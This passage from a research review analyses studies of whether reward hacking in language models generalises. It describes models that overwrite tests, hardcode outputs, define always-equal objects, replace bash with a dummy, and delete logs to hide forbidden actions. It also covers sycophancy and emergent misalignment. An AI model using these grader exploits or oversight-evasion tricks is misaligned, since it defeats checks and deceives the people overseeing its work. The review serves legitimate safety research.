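| Test | The model sorts a person's email, including a complaint about the model | Mark the complaint as safe to ignore |

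Three of the training sets reward telling people what they already believe, so the test set about approval is similar to them. The code and email sets are less similar. But the model never has to look for a flaw, because every question includes the exploit as one of its options. The code question even includes a statement that the tests alone will decide the model's score.

In the main experiment, the model produced its own training examples. It wrote five answers to each question, each after private reasoning that the scorer ignored. The researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer and repeated the cycle 15 times, using 100 questions from each training set per round. This method, expert iteration, amplifies whatever the model already does some of the time. If the model gives the hacking answer in 20% of its attempts, the chance of at least one hack in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵,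 so about 67% of the next examples will be hacks. If it starts at 1%, the share is only about 5%.

After the 15 rounds, the model hacked the four test sets 2.6 times as often as before, on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on email to 19 points on code.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label samples of the model's private reasoning from before and after training. After training, the model reasoned more often about what the other person believed and how someone would evaluate its answer. They suggested that transfer occurs because training reinforces the reasoning that leads to exploits and, when there are several hackable datasets, most strongly reinforces the reasoning that works on all of them. That reasoning then carries over to new hackable tasks. This shared reasoning corresponds to the direction u in the additive model, written out as text. The labels are consistent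 with this explanation but don't establish it, since the reasoning could have changed alongside the behaviour without causing it.

A second experiment compared training with and without written reasoning, this time using examples written by GPT-4. The researchers told one version of GPT-4 to want human approval above everything else, and kept only its high-scoring answers. They told another to be helpful, honest and harmless. About half the questions were hackable. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on each set of answers and compared both with a copy that was not fine-tuned. They also tried putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

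In all four versions (fine-tuning or prompting, with or without reasoning), the approval-seeking examples raised hacking on held-out datasets to between 1.3 and 2.0 times the rate of the better comparison model. The fine-tuned models hacked 35% of the time when they wrote out their reasoning and 25% when they didn't. Written reasoning may increase transfer, but some transfer happens without it. The examples with reasoning also spelled out the motive for hacking, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the models wrote out their reasoning.

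Training on the honest examples, which served as a control, also raised the rate of hacking in most versions. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, or that the training helped the model understand the question format. The 2.6-fold rise is measured only against the same model before training, so part of it may come from these effects.

Similarity between the training and test datasets mattered most in the prompting version with reasoning. Hacking spread strongly when the researchers trained on three of the training datasets and tested on the fourth, but poorly to the four test datasets, which are less like the training sets than the training sets are like one another. Hacking on the code questions increased the most under expert iteration, but did not increase when the researchers fine-tuned on GPT-4's examples with reasoning.

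This study's closest test of the effect of variety was a third experiment, which used only one kind of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of the model's answers that agreed with a user's opinion, and a comparison copy on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. The first copy hacked more than the comparison copy on every dataset except code and email, the two that looked least like flattery. Training on one kind of exploit therefore transferred to similar exploits but not to more distant ones. Expert iteration on four kinds did transfer to the code questions, which fits the idea that variety widens transfer. However, the two experiments also differed in training method and number of examples, so the comparison is loose.

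Five of the eight datasets had sound versions, in which the honest answer scores highest. On average, models trained on hacking examples scored lower on these than models trained on honest ones, although the size and direction of the difference varied. The model trained on flattery alone did worse than both of its comparison models. A reward-seeking model should not score lower on a sound task, so these models had probably learned a cruder habit, such as agreeing with people whether or not that raises their score.

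The researchers listed several reasons for caution. Between 50% and 100% of their training questions were hackable, far more than they expected in real training. The exploits were so simple that a model sometimes chose them without any bad intent. The researchers had also built harder exploits, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not carry out some of them even when told to. Both models in the study were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

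Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They took a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and trained it on a sequence of environments whose exploits grew more complex and more blatant, beginning with flattery. The trained model overwrote the code that computed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, while the original model never did in 100,000. The original rate was therefore probably below 0.003%, so the increase was real, but the behaviour remained very rare. Wang and colleagues read this as direct evidence that flawed graders can train "a reusable exploitative relationship to the reward channel itself". It is weaker evidence about unrelated errors, because each environment in the sequence prepared the model for the next, whereas padding an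 essay does not prepare a model to copy test outputs.

Wang and colleagues also describe *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on low-stakes demonstrations. The assessment here does not include that paper's results.

### Thirteen new ways to fool a test

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested exploits much closer to those in real coding tasks. Its djinn dataset contains about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader. There is also a secure grader, and a hack usually passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one. Every problem description includes a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

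The flawed graders vary a lot in how hard they are to exploit. The simplest accepts any program with a particular string in a comment. One of the hardest passes data to the program and then computes the correct answers from that same data, so a program that alters the data also alters the correct answers.

EleutherAI fine-tuned four models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (sizes in billions of parameters). The training set had 371 examples covering 13 of 26 exploit types. The test set covered the other 13, and EleutherAI ran it both with and without a prompt that told the model to look for exploits.

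When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the held-out ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Qwen's low rate can't be due to a lack of ability, because it did as well as GPT-OSS when told to look. Fine-tuning made Qwen better at exploits it hadn't seen in training, but not much more inclined to use them without being told to.

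Fine-tuning mostly made the models more consistent at finding exploits they could already find when asked before training, and only occasionally added a new one. For example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed to replace the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match only after fine-tuning, even though that exploit was not in their training set.

EleutherAI later published descriptions of the individual exploits, which make it possible to judge how new the held-out types really were. Some of them have near-twins in the training set:

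| Exploit in training | Held-out exploit | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Read the expected outputs from a file in a predictable place | Import a helper module that holds the expected output | The answers are within the program's reach |
| Put a special token in a comment, which makes the grader skip the tests | Put a special string in the code, which does the same | A magic phrase |
| Signal that each test should be skipped, which the grader counts as a pass | Return a particular error code, which the grader counts as a pass | A failure that counts as success |
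| Submit buggy code to a grader with too few tests | Store the answers to a small, fixed set of tests | Thin testing |

The later work divided the types slightly differently, for example by training on the replaced comparison function, which the first study had held out. The pairs above therefore show how close the types in djinn are to one another, but may not match the first study's split exactly. Other held-out types have no clear counterpart among the trained types, such as a grader that lets the program supply its own test cases or the function that decides whether it passed.

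Of the levels described earlier, the near-twins share a fairly narrow one, such as "the answers are readable" or "a magic phrase skips the tests". A model could do well on them by slightly adapting exploits it already knows. EleutherAI called its two sets of exploits "highly aligned in style, format and genre", since every problem was a programming question with some possible exploit. A model that trains only on such problems never has to learn when an exploit is absent. In the additive model, this means that training lacks the sound tasks that would otherwise weaken the habit.

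The first study also did not report results for a model fine-tuned on honest solutions, a check that proved useful in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. The later work partly addressed this by fine-tuning control models on ordinary benchmark answers and on "misaligned" ones. Neither control exceeded EleutherAI's threshold of a 10% exploit rate, so fine-tuning on just any data was not enough to reach it. Some of the apparent hacks on djinn are also accidents, which the later work examines. Qwen 3 4B passed many of the graders that had too few tests because they missed bugs in its honest programs.

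### Why reinforcement learning on djinn stalled

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning after reinforcement learning on the same problems produced very little hacking. For the reinforcement learning, it mainly used Qwen 3 models because they were good enough at coding and small enough for its budget. It tried single attempts and several attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits, and different training settings. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores, a measure of hacking, grew five times more slowly than the reward. Many of those gaps came from honest programs with bugs rather than the intended hacks, because some flawed graders had too few tests to catch the bugs.

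EleutherAI suspects that the two results are related, and that Qwen models hack slowly in reinforcement learning because they do not easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to the next, so they would have to discover each exploit from scratch. This explanation is still a guess. EleutherAI planned to continue with GPT-OSS 20B, which had shown more transfer in the fine-tuning experiments.

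*qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (August 2026), a model card, describes an attempt to get past this obstacle. The developers trained Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking, including about 3,000 on djinn's exploits, and then retrained it on ordinary conversations to restore its chat and coding skills. Before any reinforcement learning, they asked it to hack and told it how the flawed grader worked. The retrained model hacked the grader in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the unmodified model. Its rate of honest solutions fell from 15.3% to 7.9%.

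Most of its exploits belonged to the three types that the unmodified model already used most. The documents had also described subtler exploits, such as reading answers left behind in another part of the program, but the model did not pick those up. During reinforcement learning on problem sets rich in the three types, the model was exploiting almost every grader within tens of steps. On sets where those types were rare, exploitation did not rise sharply. A small difference in the starting rate of exploitation can greatly change the result of reinforcement learning, but here reinforcement learning amplified a few exploits that the model already had, and the card gives no evidence that the model searched for unfamiliar ones.

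### From small harms to serious ones

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) describes the largest of these datasets, 8,993 tasks built to test whether learning to hack in minor ways leads a model to hack in seriously harmful ways. OpenAI's o3 wrote the tasks. Each prompt gives the model a particular job, states that it is undergoing reinforcement learning, explains exactly how it will be scored, and lists the available commands. The model replies once, with the commands to run.

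In one task the model pilots a drone that surveys a warehouse after a fire. The model gets one point for each hot spot in the drone's thermal images and loses 100 points if the flight log shows that it used the on-board welding torch. It can delete log entries before uploading the log, so the highest-scoring plan is to set fire to the stock with the torch and delete the entries that show this. The prompt makes clear that this is forbidden and dangerous.

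Each task of this sort also has a sound version, in which a language model made the smallest edit it could to remove the advantage of cheating. The edit either ensures that the checks would catch any misconduct or makes an honest plan score higher. In the drone task, for instance, a copy of the log that the tested model could not edit would be enough. The sound versions help to separate two kinds of model that behave the same on hackable tasks. A model that misbehaves everywhere would light the fire even if it were sure to lose 100 points, while one that misbehaves only when doing so raises its score would carry out the survey honestly.

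Code, also written by a model, decides whether each reply earned a high score and whether it included misconduct that the checks caught. Because language models produced so much of the dataset, the researchers paid two contractors to inspect 50 tasks. Of the 25 hackable tasks, 22 (88%) worked as intended and had reliable scoring code, compared with 16 of the 25 sound ones (64%). Three tasks that were supposed to be sound were hackable, and five were ambiguous.

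The contractors also rated the harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Tasks meant to involve very minor harm averaged 2.2, roughly the level of a bad restaurant recommendation or getting caught in the rain. Those meant to involve very serious harm averaged 4.1, closer to forging an eviction notice. The researchers therefore call the two groups "minor" and "serious".

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on about 750 minor-harm tasks. The training example for each task was a list of commands, without reasoning, that earned the highest possible score, by cheating if that raised the score and honestly if it did not. They also mixed in about 10,000 simple sums to keep OpenAI's safety filter from wrongly flagging the training data, so the tasks made up about 7% of the examples. They assumed that the sums made little difference but did not check.

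The training had two main versions. In one, half of the minor-harm tasks had some form of oversight that the model had to evade, such as a log it could edit. Successful hacking on serious-harm tasks with oversight rose from 28% to 78%. In the other version, none of the training tasks had oversight, so the examples never showed the model how to avoid being caught. Hacking on serious-harm tasks with oversight still rose, from 23% to 50%.

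The starting rates of 28% and 23% come from the same model on tests that the researchers describe in the same way. Each test has about 300 hackable tasks, so the five-point difference could easily be chance.

The first result is a shift of about 2.2 on the additive model's log-odds scale, and the second is a shift of about 1.2. So a little over half of the effect remained when evading oversight was also new. That is much more transfer than we would expect if the model had learned only a list of separate tricks, but it does not show what the model carried over.

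The fine-tuned models also behaved reasonably well on the sound tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that general misalignment is not the full explanation. However, more than a third of the sound tasks they inspected had some problem, which weakens this evidence. Sound and hackable tasks might also be worded differently, in which case a model could tell them apart without working out whether cheating would work. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, only on sound tasks. It hacked less than before, so practice with the format does not by itself produce hacking.

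Errors in the hackable tasks probably don't explain the main result for GPT-4.1. The inspection suggests that about 12% of these tasks are faulty. With only 25 checked, the true share could be as high as 30%, but even that is too small to account for a 50-point rise. Faulty tasks could in principle explain the 27-point rise in the second version, but only if they all happened to favour the trained model, which is unlikely.

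GPT-4.1 mini showed a smaller increase than GPT-4.1 in the first version of the experiment and no significant change in the second. This fits the prediction that a more capable model should gain more from a general habit, but it is weak evidence that larger models generalise more because it comes from a single pair of models.

The test exploits were only partly new. The tasks cover many kinds of job, and an exploit in one would be useless in another. Editing a drone's log, for example, would not help a model score well on scheduling appointments. In content, this study therefore comes closest to the unrelated errors in question. But the researchers held out levels of harm and the presence of oversight, not kinds of exploit, and they list transfer to unseen exploit strategies as a question for future work. All the tasks have the same structure and state the scoring rule. A model could succeed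 on most of them with one procedure: read how the score works, find the commands that raise it, and hide anything that would lower it. That procedure is general, but the model doesn't have to look for the flaw, because the prompt describes it.

Even without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 cheated on about a quarter of the serious-harm tasks, so the tasks themselves may encourage cheating. The researchers mention Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown in a story must eventually go off. A model that reads about a torch, a log and a way to edit the log may treat cheating as the expected ending. In 8 of 25 samples of GPT-4.1's reasoning, the researchers found signs that the model believed the situation was simulated, and in 4 of those it thought someone was testing its alignment.

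The researchers contrast their results with those of Denison and colleagues, whose model tampered with its reward in only about 0.1% of trials. They suggest that their figure of over 50% may be higher because they used a diverse set of tasks instead of a few hand-picked environments, or because they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The first explanation would support the idea that variety creates a general habit. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so the contrast does not show that variety was responsible.

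### What imitation leaves out

In every fine-tuning experiment on GPT-OSS, Qwen and GPT-4.1, the experimenters chose the examples, so unlike in ordinary training, the model doesn't need to find any exploits and every exploit it sees works. It also loses nothing by looking for exploits, so the threshold in the cost-and-gain model doesn't apply. A model that copies 371 exploits learns from all of them, whether or not the behaviour would have been worthwhile on a realistic mix of tasks.

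Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of answers that cheat may also teach it that the trainer wants cheating on tasks like these. The model might then exploit a new grader because that seems to be what the trainer wants, without any general tendency to look for flaws. The prompts in the GPT-4.1 study forbid the exploits, which ought to make the trainer's wishes clearer. However, the answers in the training examples use the exploits anyway whenever that raises the score, so the model may learn to disregard such prohibitions.

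The same problem affects EleutherAI's test without an explicit request, because the training examples still imply one. GPT-OSS and Qwen were trained on the same examples, yet only GPT-OSS kept using exploits when the prompt didn't ask for them, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

Expert iteration, as in the main GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, is less open to this objection because the model learned from its own answers and the only outside influence was the score. But expert iteration is still some way from reinforcement learning, because it never pushes the model away from a failed attempt. The GPT-4.1 researchers recommend it as a next step, partly because it would let the model reason before answering without anyone having to write the reasoning.

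The imitation experiments give fairly good evidence that the shared part of the additive model is not zero. Held-out hacking rose in all three sets, including the versions with an honest or sound-only control, so training on some exploits makes others more likely, at least in some models and between exploits that are not too different. None of the experiments varied the number of exploit types while keeping the number of examples fixed, so they do not show whether variety strengthens the transfer.

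Imitation also happens in ordinary development. Companies often fine-tune new models on earlier models' answers, some of which may contain unnoticed hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that if only 1% of such examples contain hacking, the behaviour can resurface during later reinforcement learning.

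## Does the same happen when models discover the flaws themselves during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a closer test than imitation because the model has to come across each flaw in its own attempts, and training strengthens an exploit only if it earns reward. The same is true when companies train models with reinforcement learning.

Some evidence comes from models that developers trained in the ordinary way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models from DeepSeek on identical tasks that involve running code and handling files. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. But their training also differed in other ways, and outsiders don't know which flawed graders R1-Zero met, if any. Experiments with deliberately planted flaws can show more about what a model learned from them.

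*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a built-in weakness, such as letting the model grade itself or scoring it on a proxy for what the designer wanted. The models often learned to exploit the weakness without being told to. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, they found the self-grading exploit by chance and repeated it because it scored well, whereas the proxy rewarded cheating from the start. In other cases, models hardly ever found an exploit by chance, as when EleutherAI trained Qwen models on djinn.

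### Many exploits and no hints

The experiment closest to the question of varied flaws dates from June 2026. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe training two open models on a large set of hackable coding environments. The models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, which EleutherAI had also used. Nobody told the models about the exploits in the prompt or in earlier training, but the researchers ordered the environments to encourage exploration and changed the mix as the models mastered some of them.

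Some environments were existing coding tasks that were already hackable or that the researchers edited to be hackable. They built others with exploits that a model couldn't simply memorise. They note that earlier experiments generally had one to three exploits that always worked, whatever the problem. In one of the new environments, each task checked the work in its own way, and the only thing the tests had in common was that a command returned exit code 0 if the work passed.

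Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, and between them they went on to find many:

- overwriting the test code or the data that the tests used
- reading the expected outputs and printing them
- defining an object that reports itself as equal to anything
- creating a fake version of a standard module that the tests import
- changing the test framework's settings so that it skips every test
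- importing the library function that the task asked them to write
- when asked to compress some data, saving the data in a file, handing in a short string instead, and reading the file back to "decompress" it

GPT-OSS usually thought about how to solve the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then thought at length about ways to cheat. Kimi mostly hardcoded the expected outputs, and the researchers never saw it write that it would cheat. Kimi never found an exploit in SWE-Fixer, one of the existing environments.

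In the environment with varied tests, both models also found an exploit that worked on every task, which the researchers had thought impossible. The models replaced bash, the program that runs the test commands, with a dummy that always returns 0. This didn't become the main exploit, though the researchers think it might have with longer training. An experimenter who builds in a dozen different flaws can therefore still teach only one trick, if a single exploit works on every task. In the additive model, the task-specific directions would then all be the same, and the language model would get more practice at that trick and less at finding new ones.

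### Where the hacking spread and where it stopped

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the models on environments that were absent from training. These included ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests can be passed only by cheating, and a chess match against the Stockfish program, designed by the research group Palisade, which a model can win by tampering with the game. They also used several environments of their own and the School of Reward Hacks tasks, the latter only for testing. The trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. Hacking rose even on the School of Reward Hacks tasks unrelated to software.

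In one of the new environments, the model could speed up a calculation by getting more processors than it was supposed to have. Hacking there rose steadily during training. The model also found exploits that the researchers hadn't expected, mainly doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results while the timer ran. It may have been reusing a trick it already had rather than inventing a new one, because the researchers' list of exploits from training includes working out answers before a timer starts.

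In other environments, the hacking barely spread. The researchers had expected the trained models to succeed every time in an environment called log_hacks, which resembled some of the training, but the exploit seemed too difficult for them. In a maze environment, the model could have searched the files and found that the code computing its reward was easy to game. It rarely looked, but when it did, it gamed the code successfully. Similarly, in a number-guessing environment, both models took the highest-scoring action when they found it, but they seldom explored enough to find it.

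In the transcripts of these failures, the model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. Sometimes that was enough, but at other times the model had misunderstood what the grader rewarded and didn't go back to check.

### A toolkit, or too little training

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a wide range of exploits and a weak drive to use them instead of working honestly, but not a general drive for reward. They argue that a model with a general drive would have improved fairly evenly wherever the reward could be gamed. Instead, the gains were large on tasks close to training and on tasks where it was obvious how the scoring worked, and small elsewhere.

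Uneven gains are not conclusive on their own, because a model that strongly tends to pursue reward could still misread some graders. The maze is better evidence because the model could exploit that grader when it looked, so it mainly lacked the tendency to look.

One possible cause is the slight length penalty that the researchers used during training, which they mention themselves. Suppose a familiar exploit works on 90% of tasks, and a model that always keeps searching finds another exploit on half of the rest. If a successful exploit earns a reward of 0.6, the extra searching gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 per task. If it also adds 0.06 in length penalties, training favours stopping at the first exploit. But a model that can check whether its exploit worked needs to search further on only 10% of tasks, which lowers the average penalty to 0.006, so training favours searching. This would be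 consistent with the models trying several strategies in the training environments when they had the chance, but often stopping early in unfamiliar ones. Nobody has tested this explanation.

There may also have been too few different exploits. In the additive model, with the same numbers as before, training on eight different exploits would affect a new task only about a quarter as much as a trained one, however many tasks taught each exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments required "more than a handful" of strategies. Under the additive model, transfer would therefore be patchy even if a general habit had begun to form. However, this experiment favoured such a habit in one important respect, because its training environments were hackable and so included few or no sound tasks to weaken it.

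The researchers list other reasons for caution. Almost all the environments involved software, and the models hacked much more often on software tasks than on others. The researchers may have trained the models too briefly or tried too few settings and repeat runs. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS, and towards the end of its run GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small fraction of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the cause could have affected earlier versions of the model too. They also compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with copies trained on sound versions of the same environments, so they can't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extensive training on coding tasks. The fine-tuning experiments showed that this kind of control matters.

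### Training that keeps closing the loopholes

If training rewards a model for reusing a few exploits, the experimenter can close each exploit as soon as the model finds it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 sets of rules in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that lawmakers had later added to close its loopholes. One example is the United States securities rule on trading plans for company insiders.

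The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan. A second language model worked out the plan's outcome in the simulated system and scored it. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers closed it with a patch, which they added to the next prompt, and any later plan that violated a patch scored zero. Plans that beat the best result so far earned a bonus. The model was not instructed to look for loopholes, though the growing list of patches would have shown that the rules had some.

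After training, the model had rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. An untrained copy that wrote the same number of plans in one go found 54%, so the model could already find most of the loopholes before training, and reinforcement learning added about seven points. Another untrained copy, which saw the same kind of growing list as the trained model, found 43%. This suggests that changing the weights added something that the prompt alone didn't.

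This design comes closer than the coding environments to rewarding the search itself, because no exploit keeps working for long. But the comparison measures success on the regulations used for training, so the model might have become better at finding loopholes in general or only more familiar with each regulation.

### From a number puzzle to ordinary programming

*Countdown-Code* tested transfer from a much narrower flaw. The model has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers also check separately, without telling the model, whether the arithmetic is right. A hack is an answer that passes the test but gets the puzzle wrong.

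The models only partly discovered the flaws themselves in this experiment. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, but Llama 3.1 8B still never learned to cheat.

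How a model learned to cheat affected which exploit it used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always replaced the checking function with one that accepts any answer, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, left the checker alone and changed the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took three of the models that had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The models could see at most three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a cheat. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheats among these solutions rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. On harder problems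 from LeetCode, the rates after training were between 10% and 14%.

The models also used a different exploit on HumanEval, writing programs that returned the answers to the visible tests, whereas in the puzzle they mostly tampered with the checker. For an exercise that asked for a total calculated from a list of numbers, Qwen3-8B wrote a program that gave the right answer for the two lists in the tests and zero for any other. The researchers conclude that the models generalise "the *disposition* to exploit proxy rewards rather than any specific technique".

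That is a strong conclusion for a test so similar to the training. The HumanEval prompt has the same layout as the puzzle prompt, with a solution file, a test file and a statement that only passing the test counts. The judge also looked only for hardcoded answers, so the rates don't measure how often the models tried to edit the tests.

The way the researchers calculate the rate could also exaggerate the change. The rate is the share of cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests, so it rises if the model gets worse at solving problems honestly. Suppose 50 solutions pass at first, including two cheats, which is 4%. For the rate to reach 41% with no extra cheating, honest passes would have to drop from 48 to about three. Training on the puzzle did reduce some models' ability to solve the puzzle itself honestly, but only a near-total loss of that ability on HumanEval would explain the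 whole rise.

Two other results suggest that cheating during training did cause cheating on HumanEval. Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of passing solutions after fine-tuning but in 17% after reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning added to the effect. When the researchers took away more of the reward for cheating on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%. But variety can't have caused the effect, because the training involved only one puzzle and a couple of ways to cheat at it.

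### Between code and flattery

The most distant transfer anyone has tested in reinforcement learning is between cheating on code and sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. These are close to the coding and quiz tasks in the example. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model, called the Hacker, on each in turn. The Hacker earned reward from a fixed reward model, and also for escaping detection by an "Auditor", a second network that tried to tell exploits from good answers by looking at the reward model's internal activity.

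| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on code | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Sycophancy | Cheating on code | 4.2% | 28.3% |

The two increases are similar in percentage points, but cheating on code started from a much lower rate, so it rose more in log-odds (about 2.2, versus about 0.9 for sycophancy). Each increase is roughly 60% of the log-odds shift that ordinary reinforcement learning on the tested task itself produced. That would be a lot of transfer between exploits with nothing in common.

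The result is hard to apply to ordinary training, though, because the Hacker was rewarded for escaping detection, and a general lesson about deception might transfer better than a lesson about flawed graders. Beigi and colleagues also found that transfer sped up once exploitation of the trained task had levelled off. In the additive model, learning stops at that point because all the attempts score alike. But the Auditor kept changing, which may have kept pushing the Hacker to change after it had nothing more to gain from the original exploit.

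The Hacker is compared with the model before reinforcement learning, and there is no control model trained the same way on sound tasks. This matters most for sycophancy, because the test measures whether the model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Any training that made the model less sure of its answers would probably raise the sycophancy rate. Cheating on code is less likely to increase as a side effect of training on sound tasks.

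A Hacker trained on code, sycophancy and length together exploited all three more than any Hacker trained on just one. The researchers think this suggests that experience of exploitation compounds. But that Hacker had already practised every exploit it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that variety helps with new ones.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of cheating protects against others. They used the trained Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while a fresh model went through reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the average answer length from 347 words or word-pieces to 178, and one trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The effect on code was smaller, with an Auditor trained on sycophancy lowering the cheating rate from 61.3% to 48.2%.

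The Auditor's ability to recognise exploits followed the same pattern. It scored 0.75 to 0.77 when transferring between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when code was involved. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So padded and flattering answers look alike to the reward model, while cheating on code looks quite different. Yet the Hacker's behaviour did transfer between code and sycophancy, so what transferred was probably not a common style of answer that the grader overrated.

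### Three exploits that the models already knew about

Much of the discussion of what reward hacking teaches a model goes back to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The assessment here relies only on other researchers' descriptions of that paper's design, not on its results. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

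As Yudelson and Ivanov describe the original experiment, Anthropic trained Claude models in its own coding environments, which had three known flaws. A program could define an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early with a code that signals success, or alter the report of which tests passed. Anthropic told the models about these exploits in advance, in some runs through the prompt and in others by first training them on invented documents, such as fake news articles and research papers, that mentioned the exploits. The researchers then checked for emergent misalignment and tested three remedies. Yudelson and Ivanov add that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without such help.

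Golechha and colleagues planted the same three flaws in a set of hard competitive programming problems. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data and methods, and both sizes of GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

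GPT-OSS 120B therefore failed to use three exploits that it had read about, but found many in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments that nobody had mentioned. Not knowing about an exploit evidently isn't the main obstacle. Models trained on the documents mentioned the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for untrained versions, but they hardly ever used the exploits without encouragement. A sequence of environments that made the first exploits easy to find may have helped GPT-OSS more than reading about exploits did.

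The UK experiment doesn't show whether learning one exploit led the models to others, because the tests after training covered broader misconduct and no exploits beyond the three. The most misaligned models misbehaved in roughly 4% to 15% of cases on average, and much of that came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague. GPT-OSS 120B showed little increase in misbehavior when the prompt described the exploits.

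Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misconduct in either of their models. They tried to provoke it with a training prompt that strongly condemned reward hacking, so that every hack would also be disobedience. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models' other behaviour stayed the same. A commenter on their post claims that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning also failed. If so, the published results make such misalignment look more common than it is.

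### Would more variety teach a broader lesson or a narrower one?

The experiments differ in so many ways that they can't be ranked by variety alone.

| Study | Exploits in training | Were the models told? | Distance of the test from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudelson and Ivanov | More than a handful, with further ones found by the models | No | New environments, mostly coding | Much more hacking, but patchy and with little searching |
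| Liu and colleagues | Loopholes in 72 sets of rules, each closed once found | No | The same rules | 61% of known loopholes found, against 43% to 54% without training |
| *Countdown-Code* | Editing the checker or the puzzle | By 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples | Ordinary programming problems in the same format | Cheating rose from 4% to as much as 41% of passing solutions |
| Beigi and colleagues | One type at a time | No, but training rewarded escaping detection | From code to sycophancy and back | Rises of 22 to 24 percentage points |
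| Golechha and colleagues | Three | Yes, by prompt or documents | No test on other exploits | Consistent hacking and inconsistent misalignment |

None of these studies varied the number of exploit types while keeping the rest of the training the same, so their explanations of what variety does are guesses, and two of them imply opposite effects.

Golechha and colleagues expect more variety to produce a more general habit. They argue that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, which is to memorise the exploits when there are three, but to learn one general way of seeking reward when there are a great many. This is the same compression argument as before, and it holds only if the model can find the flaws as it works.

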